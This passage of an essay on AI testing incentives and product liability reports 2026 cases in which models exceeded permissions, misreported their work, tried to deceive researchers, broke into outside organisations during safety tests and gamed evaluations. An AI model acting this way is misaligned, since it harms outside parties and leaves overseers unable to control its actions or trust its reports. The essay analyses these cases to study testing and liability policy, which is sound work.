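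Anthropic suspended the models three days later because of a US government order. The order, given on the evening of 12 June, required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

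The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable public models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that almost nobody could release a new model if the government applied this standard to all developers.

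Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. But the order was an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because it barred foreigners even though an American could have used the same jailbreak.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of about 18 days. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant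 to national security.

The suspension is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's own caution, in either direction.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability in a dangerous field. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

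OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The release began two days later. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that selected organisations would get Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. OpenAI withheld the strongest cyber abilities from most users for longer. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to secure their systems.

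A rollout over a few days is too short to reveal much about rare misuse. The restriction on cyber abilities was the more important precaution because it didn't depend on noticing an attack in time.

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, who heads its safety systems, said that the model was better than its predecessors in some ways but did not stay reliably within its task and permissions, or describe its work to users well enough. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

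GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which test results stopped a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had launched a GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, then rolled it back. It could have taken the same approach with Astra, but a model that works on its own and exceeds its permissions may delete or disclose data before anyone notices, and a rollback would not undo that.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after confirming the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was available the same day to developers and to subscribers on several paid plans. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that OpenAI also rated this model Critical in cybersecurity and again restricted some high-risk requests. A Critical rating therefore no longer kept a model from general release.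 OpenAI limited access to dangerous abilities, and cancelled a release only when the model did not stay within its limits.

OpenAI came closer to the strategy in "The Oracle's Gambit" with GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model. It released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to admit the rest of its approved security testers over the following weeks. The same day, it opened the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all of those testers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had already used the new model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes.

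The model in "The Oracle's Gambit" has a single defender, whereas OpenAI has to decide which defenders to trust. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. For defenders without access, a restricted release is better than no release only if they benefit from patches other people write.

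### When the test itself does the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a safety test. Anthropic later found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. When AISI tested both companies' models, the models also took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

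The outsiders had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the products. Public release did not cause the harm. OpenAI said later tests indicated that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in ordinary use.

The basic model counted only the money spent on each week of testing. If testing can also hurt outsiders, that harm should be counted too. In the earlier example of irreversible harm with a cheap fix, each week cost 20 and the best testing period was 46.3 weeks. If each week also does 20 of expected harm to outsiders, the best period falls to 39.4 weeks, but a developer that ignores this harm will still test for 46.3.

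However, making testing safer is usually a better remedy than shortening it. If better isolation of the test systems costs another 5 a week and prevents the harm, the best testing period is 44.1 weeks and total cost is about 1,350 instead of 1,970. Safer testing costs society less than brief testing, but the developer will pay for the isolation only if it bears some of the harm or cares about preventing it.

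METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training.

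METR also points out that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it. A developer can end the risk from public users by taking the model offline, but someone could still steal it as long as the developer keeps a copy. METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff use the model widely, and to improve security and monitoring inside the company.

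OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. After a later pause, the company resumed training its most capable models only once it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

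### Evaluators with too little time

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, reports that some independent evaluators now had only days with a new model instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection with capped use, so they could not run large tests before release. The thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5 were therefore not typical.

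Good tests had also become expensive. Many existing ones were now so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that his company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

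Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. He also said that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers, who give them access voluntarily. This makes it hard for evaluators to demand another month of testing.

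In the basic model, the right response to slower testing depends on how much harm a leftover fault would do. Suppose testers find faults half as fast, so that λ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If a leftover fault causes a loss of 5, the best testing period falls from 9.2 weeks to 4.5, because testing is no longer worth much. If it causes a loss of 205, nearly all of it irreversible harm, the best period rises from 46.3 weeks to 78.7. Evaluators of models that could cause severe, lasting harm should therefore get more time as their work gets harder.

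### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts much of what METR wrote but draws a different lesson. If an AI company uses a model internally to build the next one, and the first model has dangerous goals, the second may inherit them. By the time the company considers releasing the second model, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying the release does not prevent this, because the company keeps using the model internally.

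Delay also means the public sees older models than the company uses. Governments and voters understand less about what AI can do and have less time to react, while the company and a few officials gain power from a tool nobody else has. Outside researchers can't use the newest model to study AI safety. According to the essay, sharing the model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, probably doesn't give society most of these benefits of public release.

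The essay therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The essay itself raises several good objections. Criminals can misuse a public model, and rival companies can use it to speed up their own AI research, which the essay considers plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. The essay also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months.

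That concession makes the essay easier to reconcile with "The Oracle's Gambit". Landolt and colleagues count only damage from cyberattacks over 48 weeks, while the essay is mostly concerned with losing control of AI over several years. A developer could give defenders a few months' head start, as the paper suggests, and slow its internal use of the AI model during that time, as the essay recommends. Delay is hardest to defend when the company uses those months to build a much more capable model in private, because the public may then face a sudden jump in abilities instead of a series of small steps.

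A cyber risk that falls short of a global catastrophe can also justify some delay. If attackers had used Mythos to break into hospitals and banks, those institutions would have suffered real losses, most of which the essay's standard leaves out.

### Why the companies held back

Government pressure fully explains the Fable 5 suspension and probably explains some of the extra testing Anthropic promised afterwards. It explains the limited release of Mythos Preview less well, because Anthropic made that decision in April, before the June export controls. Anthropic was already in contact with officials, though, so they may have influenced the decision.

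OpenAI's fear of its own losses would be enough to explain why it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done. Paying customers would have noticed this, and few businesses would pay for such a model. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another public incident could have been very expensive.

Concern for others is a more plausible motive in the case of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave up sales while its partners repaired software that the general public uses. But a major attack using the model would also have damaged Anthropic, so concern for others and self-interest could each explain the decision.

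Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the change removes the promise in a close race, when the pressure to cut testing is strongest. Anthropic also restricted only the public release of Mythos Preview, not its development.

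How carefully a company tests its models is better evidence of its motives, because a break-in during a test hurts outsiders without making the product worse for customers. A company that cared only about its own losses would be careful with releases and less careful with tests, at least until an incident became public. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applies an extremely high standard when it offers them to users. Both companies' breaches fit the pattern of taking less care with tests than with releases, although they would also fit an honest failure to realise what the models could do.

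A company's delay in telling its victims is harder to explain by ignorance. According to UA.News, an OpenAI model gained access to a government health statistics service in Australia in June 2026, and Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to report it.

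## Liability law and the cost of harm before the fix

Harm after release, like a break-in during a safety test, costs an AI developer little unless someone makes it pay for the damage, which liability law can do. A developer that expects to pay for the harm a fault does before the fix will count that harm when deciding how much to test. The commercial reasoning that would otherwise produce moral hazard then leads the developer to adjust its testing efficiently.

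### Paying a share of the outside harm

In the basic model, a cheap fix costs the developer 5, and each leftover fault does 15 of harm to other people before the repair. Let s be the share of this outside harm that the developer expects to pay. A leftover fault then costs it 5 + 15s, and its best testing period is

T = (1/λ)·ln[λN(5 + 15s)/c]

The table keeps the earlier values of 100 for N, 0.1 for λ and 20 for c.

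| Share of outside harm the developer pays | Best testing period for the developer | Faults at release | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 weeks | 40 | 983 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 weeks | 16 | 687 |
| 1 | 23.0 weeks | 10 | 660 |

Making the developer pay for half the harm removes about nine-tenths of the avoidable cost, because the first extra weeks of testing find the most faults. It also means that cutting the cost of a fix from 20 to 5 lowers total cost from 779 to 687, rather than raising it as it did when the developer paid nothing.

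In practice, s depends on which harms the law covers and how often victims claim and win. If the law covers 60% of the harm and victims recover half of that, s is 0.3 and the developer tests for 15.6 weeks.

Liability also gives developers a financial reason to make repairs quickly. Suppose the harm of 15 builds up over three days, at 5 a day. A developer that has to pay for that harm would spend up to 10 more on a fix that takes one day instead of three.

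### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly makes software a product. The explanatory recitals in the text prepared for signature, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), specify that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A free chatbot can count, because it doesn't matter whether users pay.

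Victims have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone the product injures can claim compensation, including people who never used it.

A company can't exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. Warnings alone don't make a dangerous product safe. A developer therefore can't shift the risk of injury to users just by labeling a model "experimental", even if they got it at a discount.

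The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. A model launched in the EU in November 2026 stays under the old rules, but an update that changes it substantially can bring it under the new ones.

The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. A book of dangerous diet advice is information, while a program that writes such advice for a particular user is software. Courts will have to decide which rule applies when the program works as intended but its advice is harmful.

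### Faults that appear after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control.

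According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's government justified its proposed version of the law by arguing that manufacturers who control a product through updates can still prevent defects after it has left the factory. A cheap fix therefore gives the developer more responsibility after release.

The recitals of the European Union's directive limit this responsibility. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install one. If an injured person carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm, a court can reduce the compensation. But a manufacturer owes the same compensation for harm from a security flaw even if a criminal exploited the flaw.

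Releasing an update isn't enough to prove that the earlier version was defective. If it were, a developer might delay a fix for fear of helping the people suing it.

The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer can't use the defence just because it ran no tests. If the manufacturer still controls the product after launch, the standard also includes knowledge that became available after launch.

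These rules fit hosted models well but open-weight models less well. Someone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer, but a victim may never find the person who removed the model's safeguards. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model to promote its paid services. A developer might reduce its liability for later defects by giving up the ability to fix them, though it could still be liable for defects present at release.

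### What victims have to prove

Victims of a faulty AI model rarely have access to its test records. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has made a plausible case. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the developer can try to prove otherwise.

Courts must also help victims who face excessive technical difficulty in proving their case. These victims need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, depending on which is too hard to prove. Under the European Union's recitals, they don't have to explain how an AI system works or why it is hard to understand.

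Disclosure gives some of the benefit of publishing test records, but only after someone has been hurt and sued. It can't produce the results of tests that the developer never ran, so a developer might prefer not to run a test whose result could be used against it in court. No-fault liability weakens this motive, because the developer can owe compensation whether or not it knew about the defect.

### Which harms count

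The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property they use only for work or for data they use even partly for work. The table applies these rules to harms like those in the earlier cases, assuming the victim can prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

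| Harm | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| An airline loses revenue when its computers crash | No, because the airline is a company |
| A passenger pays for a hotel after a cancelled flight | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| A chatbot's encouragement leads to a user's death | Yes |
| A sexualised picture humiliates a woman who never used the product | Only if she suffers medically recognised psychological harm or another covered injury |
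| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A thief copies someone's medical records | No, although data protection law may provide a claim |

The directive would therefore have done little about most of the losses in the CrowdStrike case, including those behind the Delta dispute, but it could matter a great deal in cases like those over GPT-4o. It also offers more protection against data deletion than against data leaks, although leaks may be harder to undo. Other laws may fill some of these gaps.

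The directive may also not cover harm during pre-release tests. A company has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Organisations such as Hugging Face couldn't claim for their own losses anyway.

### National laws in late 2026

EU countries had to write these rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. But Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) had already listed Lithuania as finished too, and Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four countries had finished by 3 November.

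The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally let one private party sue another until the country has written it into national law. Courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a victim in a country that is late in adopting it may have a weaker claim than a victim in Germany.

The final national laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose to help victims who have difficulty proving their case even when that difficulty is not "excessive", which may conflict with the directive.

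German courts will be able to order third parties, as well as the company being sued, to hand over evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) lists suppliers, software providers and safety authorities as examples. These third parties might also include an outside company that tested an AI model, although third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that the draft law's broad scope and weak protection of trade secrets could make products more expensive, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Liability is supposed to raise prices somewhat, because they then include harm that victims used to bear. His concern about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, and parliament added an expert review procedure to protect them.

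The UK has not changed its law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and its final report is due late that year.

### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether it covers chatbots. Traditionally, a product is a physical object that someone sells or distributes. Software companies can argue that they provide a service, or that a chatbot's words are speech and not a product.

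In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's death. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app, but not ideas expressed in it. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may require California's courts to decide whether product liability law covers such defects.

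Even if a chatbot counts as a product, American victims may have to prove more than European ones. Many states require people who sue over a dangerous design to show that the company could reasonably have chosen a safer one. In the GPT-4o cases, for example, the families might point to an earlier version or a competitor's model as the safer design. This requirement is close to a test of whether the developer took reasonable care.

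Such a rule can still produce the right amount of testing. Suppose a court knows that the right amount is 23.0 weeks and makes the developer pay for all the harm if it tests for less. The developer will then test for 23.0 weeks to avoid paying anything. But the court has to work out the right amount, whereas under no-fault liability the developer can do this itself.

Audits can provide information about how careful a company is before anyone is hurt. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for AI developers. Holmstrom's work on hidden effort suggests that even imperfect information can help if somebody acts on it. But an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own rules can't show whether those rules require enough testing.

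### Losses too large for the developer to pay

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, because any loss beyond its assets costs it nothing extra. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a release has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million because it can't pay more than it has. More testing would cost $80 million and halve the risk. This would save society $500 million on average but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cares only about its own losses would skip it.

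The share of a loss that a company can pay shrinks as the loss grows beyond what the company has. A company with $10 billion could pay all of a $5 billion loss, a tenth of a $100 billion loss, and a hundredth of a $1 trillion loss. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest harms, for which the basic model calls for the most testing.

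A rule based on reasonable care is less prone to this problem. If doing the $80 million round of testing would free the developer from all liability, the developer would test to avoid its whole expected payment of $100 million. This works only if a court can recognise reasonable care, and it also fails once the testing costs more than $100 million.

### Harm without a provable cause or victim

Some harm is impossible to trace to particular victims. Suppose 10 people in a million would get a certain illness anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 12. The chatbot has caused two cases, but the chance that it caused any particular case is one in six. If courts require each victim to show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, none of the 12 will win and the developer will pay nothing.

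The same rule can also make a developer pay too much. If the chatbot raises the number of cases from 10 to 25, each victim can show a 60% chance that it was the cause. All 25 victims could win, although the chatbot caused only 15 of the cases. Courts could avoid both errors by making the developer pay in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the harm, but they usually don't.

Many people with a good claim also never make one. They may not know that a model was involved, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. If only a quarter of victims recovered their losses, a court could in principle restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm by making it pay those victims four times what they lost. American courts can award punitive damages, though they rarely calculate them this way. But higher damages can't solve the problem Shavell described, because a bankrupt developer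 won't pay them.

A developer that had to pay large enough damages would have a good reason to test, even when money can't make up for the harm. A bigger problem arises when nobody can claim damages, for example when a release makes it slightly easier for many criminals to attack many people over several years.

### What insurance and prior approval can add

Compulsory insurance can make more money available for victims. If the developer in the earlier example had to carry $20 billion of insurance, victims could recover 30% of a $100 billion loss instead of 10%. The developer probably wouldn't buy much of this insurance voluntarily, because most of the payout would go to people it could otherwise leave unpaid.

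Insurance can also encourage testing, because an insurer that sees the test results can charge a careful developer less. An insurer that can't tell good testing from bad has to charge every developer the same, and being covered then gives developers less reason to test, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate the risk of rare AI disasters, and one fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once.

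The EU directive allows national compensation schemes for cases where a liable company is bankrupt. At the Bundestag hearing, Germany's federation of consumer organisations proposed setting up a fund if future incidents show a need for one, similar to the fund that protects travellers when a tour operator fails. Such a fund would help victims, but it would encourage testing only if careless developers had to contribute more.

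Prior approval works even if the developer has no money, because a regulator can require tests before anyone is hurt. This makes it most useful where liability is weakest. But the regulator needs enough expertise to judge the tests. If it demands too much, people also wait longer for useful products, as the debate over early drug approval shows.

Approval is also hard to apply to a product that changes every week. Requiring approval for every update would make urgent fixes slow and expensive, but exempting all updates would mean a developer could get approval for a safe model and then make it dangerous. A regulator could allow narrow safety fixes immediately and require new tests for updates that add abilities, but some updates, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, look minor until people use them.

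### When a developer has no reason to look for harm

Even good regulation after release can discourage a company from investigating its own product beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and studying its possible harm. More study raises the chance of discovering the harm but lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The regulator can investigate only after launch. If it learns how harmful the product is, it can ban the product or impose a fine no larger than the company's profit. If it learns nothing, it may still be able to ban the product as a precaution.

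Figueroa and colleagues first work out the rules that would lead the regulator to make the best decisions after launch. They then prove that under these rules the company doesn't study harm at all.

If nobody knows how harmful a product is, the regulator leaves it on sale when its expected harm is less than its total value. Suppose the company earns 100 and would pay a fine of 60 if the harm became known. The company could only lose money by studying the harm.

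When the expected harm is greater than the product's value, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is small enough. A regulator that cares mainly about consumers will investigate enough only if it can impose the largest possible fine, which takes the company's whole profit. The company then earns nothing from keeping its product on sale, so it has no good reason to study the harm.

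The government can restore the company's motive to study the harm by lowering the fines, limiting the regulator's budget and allowing precautionary bans, but the regulator then makes worse decisions. In a numerical example, the product is worth 2 to society. When the expected harm is 1.49, the company should ideally spend 40% of its resources studying the harm, but the losses from inducing it to do so exceed the benefits. When the expected harm is 1.65, inducing the company to study it becomes worthwhile, and the best available rules lead the company to spend 38% of its resources on this.

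Competition reduces each company's effort further, because time spent studying harm helps its rival win. In another example, a company alone in the market has a 47.5% chance of revealing the harm. With two competitors, the chance that at least one reveals it is 33% when the better-funded product usually wins, but 52% when luck matters more. The 52% chance is higher than the lone company's because the example assumes that both companies' findings are public, which may not be true of real competitors.

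The finding about fines depends on the regulator needing proof of harm to impose one. Under the EU directive, a victim can win compensation even if the company never studied the danger, so ignorance doesn't protect the company in the same way. The victim may still find it harder to prove the defect if the company has no test results to disclose.

Figueroa and colleagues also assume that the company can't easily modify its product once the harm is known, and they give asbestos, tobacco and social media platforms as examples. In their model, each dollar a company spends on reducing harm removes only one dollar of harm. A software patch may remove much more harm per dollar.

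An easy fix can strengthen or weaken a company's motive to investigate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious fault. Testing for the fault before launch costs 8 and always detects it if it is there. The fix costs 5 at any time, but if the company waits until after launch, the fault causes harm worth 60 before it is fixed.

If the company pays only for the fix, waiting until after launch to look for the fault costs it 2.5 on average and looking before launch costs 10.5, so it waits. If it also pays for the harm, waiting costs 32.5, so it looks before launch. The threat of a ban might also lead a company to look before launch if it could fix the fault only then, but an easy fix after launch removes that motive because the company can satisfy the regulator later. A regulator that closes the case once the fault is fixed therefore gives the company little reason to look earlier,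 unless the company must also pay for the harm already done.
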